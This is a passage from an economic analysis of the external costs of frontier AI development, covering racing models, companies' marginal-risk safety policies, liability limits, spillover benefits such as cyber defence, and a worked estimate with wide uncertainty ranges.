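A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk by 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39%, for the contest. The average over the two orders, which is again a Shapley value but applied to causes instead of companies, attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest.

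The order in which the two causes are removed matters because each strengthens the other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger as one that counts all of it. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would account for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average.

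Gan inferred the strength of the contest from the assumption that racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into capability research, rather than measuring how much laboratories care about winning. The split therefore shows what would have to drive laboratories that race this fast, which is weaker than evidence about what drives real ones.

Even the common rule omits most of the external cost, because it serves the laboratories' joint interest and ignores losses to everyone else. A laboratory worth $1 trillion would put the cost of a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything at $1 million. If the laboratory would lose everything because humanity went extinct, the same chance would cost the people alive today $82 billion.

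Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06% and its two rivals respond as they like, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. The rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

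Still, 18 percentage points is a large reduction for a single company. It is this large because Gan treats each laboratory's AI as a separate danger, so rivals do not automatically replace the risk that one laboratory removes.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause keeps new capabilities from the public, including criminals, but capability research can continue, and in Gan's model the race depends on that research.

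### Whether provoking rivals counts

If a developer's progress makes its rivals hurry, the extra danger from their hurrying might belong in the developer's external cost. This addition could be large. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four. For any given research share, Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant regardless of the number of laboratories, so the 22-point increase from adding a third comes entirely from everyone racing harder.

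The case for counting the danger that rivals add in response to a developer as part of that developer's marginal cost is that a counterfactual covers everything that would have been different, including other people's foreseeable reactions. The case against is that rivals make their own choices. If developers A and B both pay for the danger that B adds in response to A, the government charges for the same harm twice.

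Whether a price meant to guide A's decisions should include the harm from B's reaction depends on whether B already pays for that harm. If B pays the full external cost of going faster, it will speed up only when the gains exceed the harm, so A need not pay extra. If B pays nothing, perhaps because it operates in another country, nobody pays for the harm that A provokes, and A's charge should include it. No developer pays such a charge today, so an estimate for one company should count its rivals' reactions.

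The same reasoning applies to good influences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that responsible developers can start a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice, he writes. He adds that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A developer that takes credit for improving its rivals' safety should therefore also accept a charge for any acceleration it causes.

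Nobody has measured either effect, and it is uncertain even whether rivals would slow down or speed up in response to one developer's restraint. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows a little, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times the business each keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline uses a ratio of exactly three, at which small changes have no effect on rivals.

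### "Marginal risk" in company safety policies

Several developers have written replaceability into their safety rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organizations had published by October 2025. At least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred openly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. For example, a company might relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, on the grounds that doing so adds little risk.

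Meta's framework came closest to the counterfactual rule. A model reached the "critical" level only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without that model. In the example above, none of the three models would meet this test by July, because criminals could replace any of them with another. Each developer could then truthfully call its own contribution negligible while the harm continued at $1.5 billion a month.

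OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets several conditions for the adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition should slow a race to the bottom but would not prevent one, since each company could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

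Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, allows similar arguments but makes them harder to use. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution to them is small.

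The policy includes a stricter promise for when Anthropic is ahead. Anthropic will delay if it has built, or will soon build, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the example above, such a promise would bind only A, and only until B was close to catching up.

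*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Whether the promise now binds therefore depends mainly on how close competitors are.

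A company cannot easily judge the risk from a rival's model. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and often keep their safeguards confidential. A company that overrates a rival's model, or overlooks its protections, could relax its own safeguards and unknowingly increase the danger.

Even an accurate comparison with a rival's model justifies weaker safeguards only under certain conditions. For misuse, criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Accidents increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot exposes more people to bad medical advice. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because two models that each carry a 1% risk create a total risk of about 2%.

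Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose every company accepts a release that raises the total risk no more than 5% above its current level. After 12 releases that each raise it by the full 5%, the risk is about 80% higher, although none of them broke the rule. *Marginal risk is BS* similarly objects that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps.

Comparing each new release with a fixed baseline captures all the increases in risk since the starting date, including those that a comparison with current rivals would miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes such a baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. A regulator needs both comparisons.

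Courts may not accept replaceability as an excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that its precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, a court would still hold every owner liable.

### From developer to user

Parties along the supply chain also share responsibility. A model passes from its developer to a host, whose computers run it, then to a deployer, which builds a product on it, and then to a user. Rival developers can replace each other, so their counterfactual contributions add up to less than the total harm. In a supply chain, the harm may depend on every party, in which case the contributions add up to more than the total. If removing any one of the four parties would have prevented a $10 million fraud, each has a counterfactual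 contribution of $10 million, and the sum is $40 million.

Splitting the loss equally makes the shares add up to the total but can discourage prevention. Suppose the host could stop the fraud with monitoring that costs $3 million. If its share of the loss is $2.5 million, it would save money by doing nothing, even though the monitoring would leave society $7 million better off. It would buy the monitoring if it faced the whole $10 million loss.

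This suggests placing the charge on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, that is often the developer, which can add filters, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It may instead be the deployer, such as a bank that connects a model to its payment system without adequate checks. Criminal users deserve most of the blame, but they are hard to find and often can't pay, so a charge on them alone would prevent little.

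A developer that pays the charge can pass it on through prices and contracts, for example by charging less to deployers that check their customers' identities. It can no longer do this once it publishes a model's weights, because people who download them sign no contract and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Suppose a model with published weights enables $2 billion of harm a year with its safeguards intact, and $6 billion after someone removes them. The modified version could not exist without the original. The developer's counterfactual contribution is therefore $6 billion and the modifier's is $4 billion. Their Shapley values are $4 billion and $2 billion, respectively.

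But removing safeguards may be easy. If somebody else would have done it a week later, the modifier's counterfactual contribution falls to about $77 million, which is one week of the extra harm, while the developer's is still $6 billion. If the modification required rare skill or data, the modifier's contribution would remain $4 billion. A charge on publishing weights should therefore include the expected harm from modified versions, and the developer should pay it at release, while it can still decide not to publish. The charge would be lower if equally dangerous weights were already available, though this is as doubtful as any other comparison with rivals.

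### How climate researchers divide the damage

Researchers have already attributed climate damage to individual fossil-fuel producers. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin simulated the climate with and without a producer's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel, and converted the difference in extreme heat into economic losses. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020.

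Removing a company's emissions from a simulation is not the same as asking what would have happened if the company had never existed. If Chevron had produced less oil, the price would have risen, other companies would have pumped more, and customers would have used less. For a small cut in supply, the share that rivals do not replace is approximately

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

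where each elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1%, ignoring the sign. With illustrative elasticities of 0.2 for demand and 0.4 for supply, rivals replace two-thirds of the missing oil. Chevron's counterfactual contribution would then be roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion. Economists can estimate these elasticities from decades of oil prices and output. No comparable record shows how quickly AI developers replace each other's models.

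Another approach is to charge each company according to its share of emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial flood, the same percentage as RWE's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In 2025 a German appeals court dismissed the claim because the flood risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable.

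It is reasonable to divide responsibility for carbon damage by share of emissions because every tonne does the same damage. For AI, a court would have to choose among shares of revenue, compute and users, none of which tracks harm closely. For example, a developer with 1% of the industry's revenue could have released the open-weight model that most criminals use.

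## What to subtract: costs developers already bear and benefits to others

Charging a developer for its full share of the harm is too much if the developer already expects to pay for part of it, or if the same model benefits others. Suppose a release causes $100 million of harm and the developer expects to lose $30 million in lawsuits over it. A $100 million charge would raise the developer's costs to $130 million, and it might cancel a release that was worth making. The right charge is $70 million, less any benefits to others.

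### Costs the developer already faces

The amount to subtract for liability is what the developer expects to pay when it decides, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that victims sue and win. For fraud and hacking, this chance is probably small, since few victims could prove which model the criminal used.

Insurance shifts the cost of harm from the developer to an insurer in return for a premium. The premium still discourages harm if it rises with the danger of the developer's models, but a flat premium gives the developer no reason to hold back another release. An analyst should subtract either the premium or the expected payouts, since subtracting both would count the same loss twice.

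The price should start from the harm that remains after safeguards. In the illustrative figures from Anterola and colleagues, safety filters cut the cyber harm a public release causes each year from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion. The money spent on the filters should not be deducted as well, because a developer that spends $1 billion on filters that don't work still causes $67.9 billion of harm.

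A developer whose model contributes to a well-known disaster may also lose customers to rivals. The lost revenue doesn't compensate victims, but the prospect of losing it deters carelessness much as a fine would. An estimate used to set a Pigouvian tax should therefore subtract this loss, but one used to size a compensation fund should not.

### Losses larger than the company

A company's losses from liability and reputational damage can't exceed its total value, and insurance pays only up to the policy limit. The table assumes an uninsured company worth $1 trillion and a 30% chance that a court makes it pay for the harm it causes.

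| Harm | What the company expects to lose | Share of the harm it does not face |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion fraud wave | $0.3 billion | 70% |
| $10 trillion pandemic | $0.3 trillion | 97% |
| Extinction, valued at $82,000 trillion | $1 trillion | 99.999% |

This limit can make a project attractive to a company even when it is a bad gamble for society. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a project with a 90% chance of earning $20 billion and a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Even if the courts always make the company pay, it can lose only $50 billion. On average, the project gains its owners $13 billion but loses society as a whole $82 billion.

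The owners would also die in an extinction, but their own deaths would be a small part of the loss. If ten million people held shares and each valued their own life at $10 million, their deaths would account for $100 trillion, or about 0.1% of the loss. Far fewer people make the decisions, and Growiec and Prettner suggest that the careers of political leaders and AI chief executives point to exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

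Future generations have even less influence on the company. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, points out that they can't sue, buy insurance or bargain with those who endanger them. For the largest losses, then, only safeguards change the price much.

### Gains the developer does not capture

Much of the benefit developers create also goes to others. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year. Most of the remaining value went to customers through lower prices.

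If the same share held for AI, each $1 billion of profit from innovation would come with about $44 billion of gains for other people. That is more than twice the $18 billion a year in extra cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues' method gives for a Mythos-level model.

It is doubtful that the 2.2% carries over. It is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and the productivity data behind it leave out harms such as pollution. It also depends on how fast rivals catch up. For an innovation of lasting value, a simple formula is

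share kept = initial share × *r* ÷ (*r* + yearly erosion)

where *r* is the discount rate. An *r* of 9% reproduces Nordhaus's 2.2%. If rivals copied AI models so quickly that the share eroded by 50% a year, developers would keep about 1%. If one dominant developer began with 30% and lost only 10% of that each year, it would keep 14%, and each $1 billion of profit would come with $6 billion of gains to others instead of $44 billion.

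Most of those gains go to paying customers, who are parties to the sale. Customers already count their own gain each time they decide whether to use a model, so a charge on use should not subtract it. But a developer deciding whether to train the model ignores whatever its customers gain above the price, so a charge on training or release should subtract that amount.

Knowledge that spreads to other companies is harder to classify. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that work on defences benefits rivals and later generations, which is why companies do too little of it. A published safety method is therefore a benefit to subtract. A published method for training stronger models helps the companies that copy it but may also bring dangerous models sooner, so the estimate should include both effects.

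### Better cyber defence

There is more data on cyber defence than on any other benefit to outsiders. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Across all software, newly published critical flaws rose from 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in the seven weeks after 1 April 2026. They caution that this count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

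Much of the benefit is external. When one bank finds a flaw in software that many banks use, all of them can become safer, but the finder gains only from its own protection. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that companies may invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws.

They also think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They put the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. Both figures are for the same amount of computation, but a cheap model may need many more attempts to succeed.

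Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos to search important software for flaws, and it also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 are marked fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger.

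The fixes are about 0.6% of the findings, but this understates the success rate, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says a further 4,866 flaws were reported to maintainers, which would mean that they had fixed about 4% of those they knew about. Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side, as its staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

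The ledger also leaves out some of the benefit. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. However, false alarms take up maintainers' time. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, but VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

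To put a value on the fixes, an analyst would calculate

benefit = flaws fixed × chance that attackers would have exploited each one × loss per exploited flaw

VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two. At that rate, the 217 fixes would have prevented the exploitation of about one flaw. If that flaw would have caused as much damage as the WannaCry worm, the benefit is about $1 billion, but most flaws would cause far less damage. The rate is also rough, since attackers might exploit unfixed flaws more often than published ones.

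Even a modest benefit to others could outweigh the harm from a restricted release. Anterola and colleagues put the extra cyber harm from giving a Mythos-level model only to vetted customers at $0.32 billion a year. If those customers' fixes saved other people more than that, the release would have a negative external cost, leaving aside any risk of catastrophe. For a public release, the savings beyond what older models already make possible would have to exceed $18 billion a year. If an estimate of harm allows for defenders using AI, subtracting their gains again would count them twice.

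### How much risk growth and longer lives could justify

The largest benefits that people expect from AI are faster economic growth and longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how great a risk of extinction they could justify. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

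δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets *v* at about 6 for an average American today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.

With δ at 1% and *g* at 10%, people should keep using AI until *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which is the η in Ramsey's formula. With log utility (γ = 1), *v* rises slowly, so people would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, *v* reaches 10 after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the total risk is 2%. If δ is 2% a year instead of 1%, even people with log utility should stop immediately, because *v* starts at 6 and 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

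The second model treats AI as a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds so little in the lower rows because satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, an average American has already reached six-sevenths of that ceiling. In a 2025 talk, Jones summarized the acceptable risk for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which fits the results for γ = 3 but is too low for γ = 2.

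This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, which therefore justify much more risk. Jones discounts future years by 1% for impatience and another 1% for the yearly chance of dying, so a person's future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving mortality raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50, so people would accept a risk of up to 25% even if AI made them no richer.

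Growiec and Prettner calculate much stricter limits. With 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, their acceptable risk is 19.5% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.18% at 1.5 and 0.00085% at 2. Jones's 4.9% is nearly 6,000 times the last figure.

Most of that gap comes from how they value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. At 1.5 it is worth about 430 years, and with log utility about 11, which is why the two papers are closest there. Jones's figures are the better guide for setting a price, because they match what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

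AI might also reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, for example by helping to design vaccines. Growiec and Prettner accept this but note that AI could also help design pathogens. They consider the other risks much smaller than the risk from misaligned AI.

### A month earlier

Jones's limits apply when the alternative to having AI's benefits is never having them. A developer usually chooses between having them now and having them later, so the gain from going ahead is only the benefit during the delay.

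Suppose a new capability would raise everyone's consumption by 10%. Getting it a month earlier gives each person 10% of one month's consumption, or 0.83% of a year's. At Jones's values, the remaining life of someone with 40 years left is worth 6 × 40, or 240, years of consumption. The extra month therefore justifies an added extinction risk of at most 0.0083 ÷ 240, or about 0.0035%. If the capability halved mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, having it a month earlier would save about 0.042% of the population and justify an added risk of about that size.

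| Benefit | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | If the alternative is a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption 10% higher | 1.7% | 0.0035% |
| Mortality halved | 25% | 0.042% |

In Gan's illustrative full-speed scenario, one more month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If the catastrophe were extinction, that delay would be worth roughly 50 times as much as halving mortality a month sooner. If the delay lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, halving mortality sooner would be worth more. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until people can make it safer may be best. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, corrected in August 2025, likewise finds that a pause is best in some cases.

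Pricing a single release requires the same comparison in dollars. Suppose a developer can release a model in April or in May. The extra month of availability from an April release adds $1.5 billion of cyber harm, by Anterola and colleagues' figures. Assume the developer expects to pay $0.3 billion of that. Assume also that the model is worth $120 billion a year to other people, or $10 billion for the month. Each one-in-a-million chance of extinction again costs $82 billion.

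| Extinction risk added by releasing a month earlier | Cost of that risk | Net external cost of the earlier release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$8.8 billion |
| One in 100 million | $0.8 billion | −$8.0 billion |
| One in 10 million | $8.2 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| One in a million | $82 billion | $73.2 billion |

Pigou's reasoning supports a subsidy for releasing in April if the risk is below about one in 9 million, and a charge if it is higher. An analyst who subtracted the whole year's benefit of $120 billion from one month's harm would recommend a subsidy of $36.8 billion in the last row, where the developer should pay $73.2 billion.

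If a rival were going to release an equivalent model in the middle of April, the developer's release would add only two weeks of benefits and cyber harm. The break-even risk would fall to about one in 19 million, but the added extinction risk might not fall, because each developer could lose control of its own model.

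## A worked estimate, and why results span orders of magnitude

Estimating the external cost of one training run requires combining all of these uncertain inputs. The estimate below is only an illustration. It applies the formula to one hypothetical model using low, middle and high values, most of them based on assumptions rather than measurements.

### One hypothetical model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, spends $1 billion on the compute, and sells public access for two years. All three numbers are assumptions. The marginal external cost of the run is

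**share × (2 × yearly misuse harm + added probability × loss − 2 × yearly benefits to others)**

where the share is the part of these effects that would not have occurred without this developer.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse harm added per year | $0.1 billion | $18 billion | $150 billion |
| Added probability of extinction | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss from extinction | $13,000 trillion | $82,000 trillion | $2.1 million trillion |
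| Developer's share | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Benefits to others per year | $44 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| **Cost per training run** | **−$1.8 billion** | **$26.5 billion** | **$210 trillion** |
| Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP | −$1.8 million | $26.5 million | $210 billion |
| Cost per dollar of training compute | −$1.80 | $26.50 | $210,000 |
| Cost per year of deployment | −$0.9 billion | $13.3 billion | $105 trillion |

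The inputs come from the following sources:

- **Misuse harm.** The middle value is the cyber harm that a Mythos-level model adds to what older models make possible, by Anterola and colleagues' method. The low value applies the same proportional increase, 36%, to the lowest estimate from crime records. The high value assumes that criminals' existing attacks improve too ($48 billion) and adds Righetti's $100 billion for engineered viruses.
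- **Loss.** The low value reduces the value of a life in proportion to income, and the middle value uses the American figure for everyone. The high value also counts future generations, at a discount rate of 0.1%.
- **Share.** A rival releases an equivalent model after two weeks, after six months, or not at all.
- **Benefits.** The model earns $1 billion a year in profit from innovation, and the developer keeps 2.2% or 14% of the total value it creates. The high case assumes no benefits to others.

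The high value for the added probability comes from Gan's model of three racing laboratories. If all three arrive a month sooner, the cumulative hazard rises by 0.083. Gan splits the hazard equally among them, so one laboratory arriving a day sooner adds about 0.0009. When the total probability of catastrophe is 75%, that raises it by about 0.02 percentage points. If the scenario itself has a 50% chance of happening, the added probability is about 1 in 10,000. The one-day speedup is an assumption, and Gan's catastrophe is a loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

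If the same proportions held for the superforecasters' total risk of 0.38%, a day's speed-up would add about 2.5 in a million. The middle value therefore corresponds to a run that speeds up one laboratory by about ten hours. The low value is a guess for a model that barely advances the frontier. The true value could be negative if faster development is safer.

The formula does not subtract court awards. If victims of misuse recovered a tenth of their losses from the developer, the middle result would fall by only $0.9 billion. The formula also subtracts nothing for catastrophic risk because, as Faivre and Cen note, companies' decisions about releasing and scaling up models do not reflect its cost.

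Dividing by compute makes the result look like a carbon price, but the answer depends on which compute the analyst counts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Much of a developer's compute may go to experiments instead of the final run. If the final run used a tenth of the compute that went into the model, counting all of that compute would lower the middle figure from $26.50 to $2.65 per dollar.

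Efficiency gains cause a similar problem. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the pieces of text that models process. It points out that a tax on FLOP halves when a company needs half the computation for the same output. If a developer could train the hypothetical model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model's harm would stay the same, but its external cost per 10²⁴ FLOP would double.

### Which inputs matter most

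The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. One power of ten is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100.

| Input changed | Cost per run with the low-case value | With the high-case value | Powers of ten between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability | $6.0 billion | $2.1 trillion | 2.5 |
| Loss | $9.3 billion | $531 billion | 1.8 |
| Developer's share | $2.1 billion | $106 billion | 1.7 |
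| Misuse harm | $17.6 billion | $92.5 billion | 0.7 |
| Benefits to others | $7.5 billion | $29.5 billion | 0.6 |

The added probability of catastrophe ranks first, even though misuse harm limits how far a lower probability can reduce the total. The probability varies by five powers of ten, but at one in a billion the catastrophe term is already negligible next to the misuse term. The two terms are equal when the added probability is about one in 2.3 million. Below that, better crime statistics would improve the estimate a lot, but they would hardly matter in the high case, where misuse makes up about 0.1% of the total.

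How the size of the loss ranks among the inputs, by how much each changes the result, depends on an ethical choice about whom to count. If only people alive today count, the loss ranges from $13,000 trillion to $82,000 trillion, which changes the result by less than half an order of magnitude and ranks last. If ten trillion future people count, without discounting, the loss changes the result by 3.7 orders of magnitude and ranks first.

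The developer's share multiplies everything else, so changing it changes the result proportionally. Applying it to the catastrophe term favors the developer, since a rival's similar model does not prevent this one from escaping control. If the share applied only to misuse and benefits, the middle result would be $88 billion.

Safety policy also affects the added probability, but doesn't always lower it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Suppose one run always accounts for the same fraction of the cumulative hazard. In the less dangerous scenario, the policy then cuts the run's added probability by about 40%. In the more dangerous one, the added probability barely changes, because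 the policy halves the run's hazard but doubles the chance of surviving every other danger.

Changing every input together gives a much wider range. Excluding benefits to others, the estimated external cost of a single training run is $4.3 million in the low case and $210 trillion, or almost two years of world output, in the high case. These estimates are 7.7 orders of magnitude apart. Including benefits makes the low case negative, so the gap can no longer be expressed in orders of magnitude.

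### Why the average is far above the middle

The high case matters for an expected cost even though the inputs are unlikely to all take their most extreme values at once. Unlikely combinations can add more to the expected cost than all the other combinations together.

Suppose a cost starts at $1, and each of three coin tosses either multiplies or divides it by ten. The possible results are $1,000, $10, $0.10 and $0.001, with chances of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The average is about $129, and 97% of it comes from the one case in eight where every toss multiplies. The average is above $1 because multiplying $1 by ten adds $9, while dividing it by ten removes only $0.90.

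Analysts usually use a smooth version of this, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Its mean and median are related by

**mean ÷ median = e^(σ² ÷ 2)**

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A standard deviation of one power of ten makes σ about 2.3, so the mean is 14 times the median. When independent lognormal factors multiply, their values of σ² add up, so three such factors give a ratio of 14 × 14 × 14, or about 2,800.

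If the low and high values of the probability, the loss and the share in the worked estimate are the ends of 90% ranges, their combined uncertainty is about the same as that of three factors with a standard deviation of one power of ten each. The middle value of the catastrophe term is $20.5 billion after applying the share, so its mean would be about $58 trillion.

Half of that mean comes from outcomes with a combined chance of about one in 30,000, each costing at least 8 million times the median. Here that is about $170,000 trillion, or twice the value placed on the lives of everyone now alive. Even with the high-case loss, which counts future generations, one training run could cost that much only if it added about 8 percentage points to the probability of extinction. A lognormal distribution also allows impossible probabilities and shares above 100%, so an analyst has to cut it off somewhere,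 and the mean depends heavily on the cutoff. Removing the worst 1% of outcomes lowers the mean by 95%, to about 140 times the median.

A simulation with 10,000 random draws would include none of those one-in-30,000 outcomes about 70% of the time, so its average would usually be much too low. Running it again could give a very different answer.

A tax based on expected harm would therefore probably be much higher than the $26.5 billion median. Reducing the uncertainty would lower the expected cost even if the median stayed the same. Halving the standard deviation of one of the three factors would cut the ratio of mean to median from about 2,800 to about 390.

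### Earlier attempts at a number

One informal online calculation puts the charge at $45,000 a year for each AI researcher a company employs. It takes a 2017 estimate that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI, and scales this up to $1 billion to remove all of it. Dividing by 20,000 researchers gives $50,000 each, close to the published figure. By the same calculation, a company could instead hire one safety researcher, at $100,000 a year, for every two people working on capabilities.

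The funding estimate measures the cost of reducing the risk, which can be very different from the damage. A 1% yearly chance of losing $82,000 trillion, divided among 20,000 researchers, is $41 billion per researcher per year, about 900,000 times the funding estimate. If both numbers were right, safety research would be worth far more than it costs. The funding estimate is more doubtful for this purpose, because it assumes that removing the last 1% of the risk would cost no more than removing the first. It also treats $1 billion as enough to remove the risk, even though the charge recurs every year.

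Sammet and Wale, in a proposal for an AI governance hackathon, suggested a tax on training data instead. The tax equals the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the bytes of training data times a constant. They chose the constant so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, the size they give for GPT-3, would owe $1 billion. A small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little.

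They call this a Pigouvian tax, but they don't use an estimate of harm to set it. The $1 billion target is about 200 times the cost of the training run, or $200 per dollar of compute. That is about eight times the middle result above and a thousandth of the high one. The formula would fit a $10 billion target equally well, so the figure reflects how strongly the proposers want to discourage large models.

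A commenter on the proposal objected that the danger depends on how close a model is to the frontier, not on its absolute size. A fixed charge per parameter and byte would make a company that trains a model behind the frontier pay as if it had advanced it. Sammet and Wale allow for adjusting the constant over time, but the adjusted charge would still be the same for equally large models.

### The spread in carbon prices

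Estimates of the social cost of carbon also vary widely, despite decades of research. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median was $39 a tonne and the mean $132, and 90% of the values spanned about two orders of magnitude. The long upper tail pulls the mean to 3.4 times the median. Estimates for AI have the same problem, but more severely.

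Individual studies report narrower ranges. Rennert and colleagues (2022) estimated $185 a tonne, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) puts the cost above $1,200, with a 95% range of $399 to $2,015. The bottom of this range is close to the top of the earlier one, so neither range includes the uncertainty about which method is right.

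Most of the difference comes from the choice of evidence. Earlier studies generally compared a country's economy in its warmer and cooler years. Bilal and Känzig instead used changes in the global average temperature, which predict droughts, storms and other extremes better. They found that 1°C of lasting warming lowers world output by more than 20%, compared with at most 3% in comparable earlier work. When they put local temperatures into their own model, the cost fell to $149 a tonne. Discounting also matters, and rates close to 1% raise their figure above $2,500.

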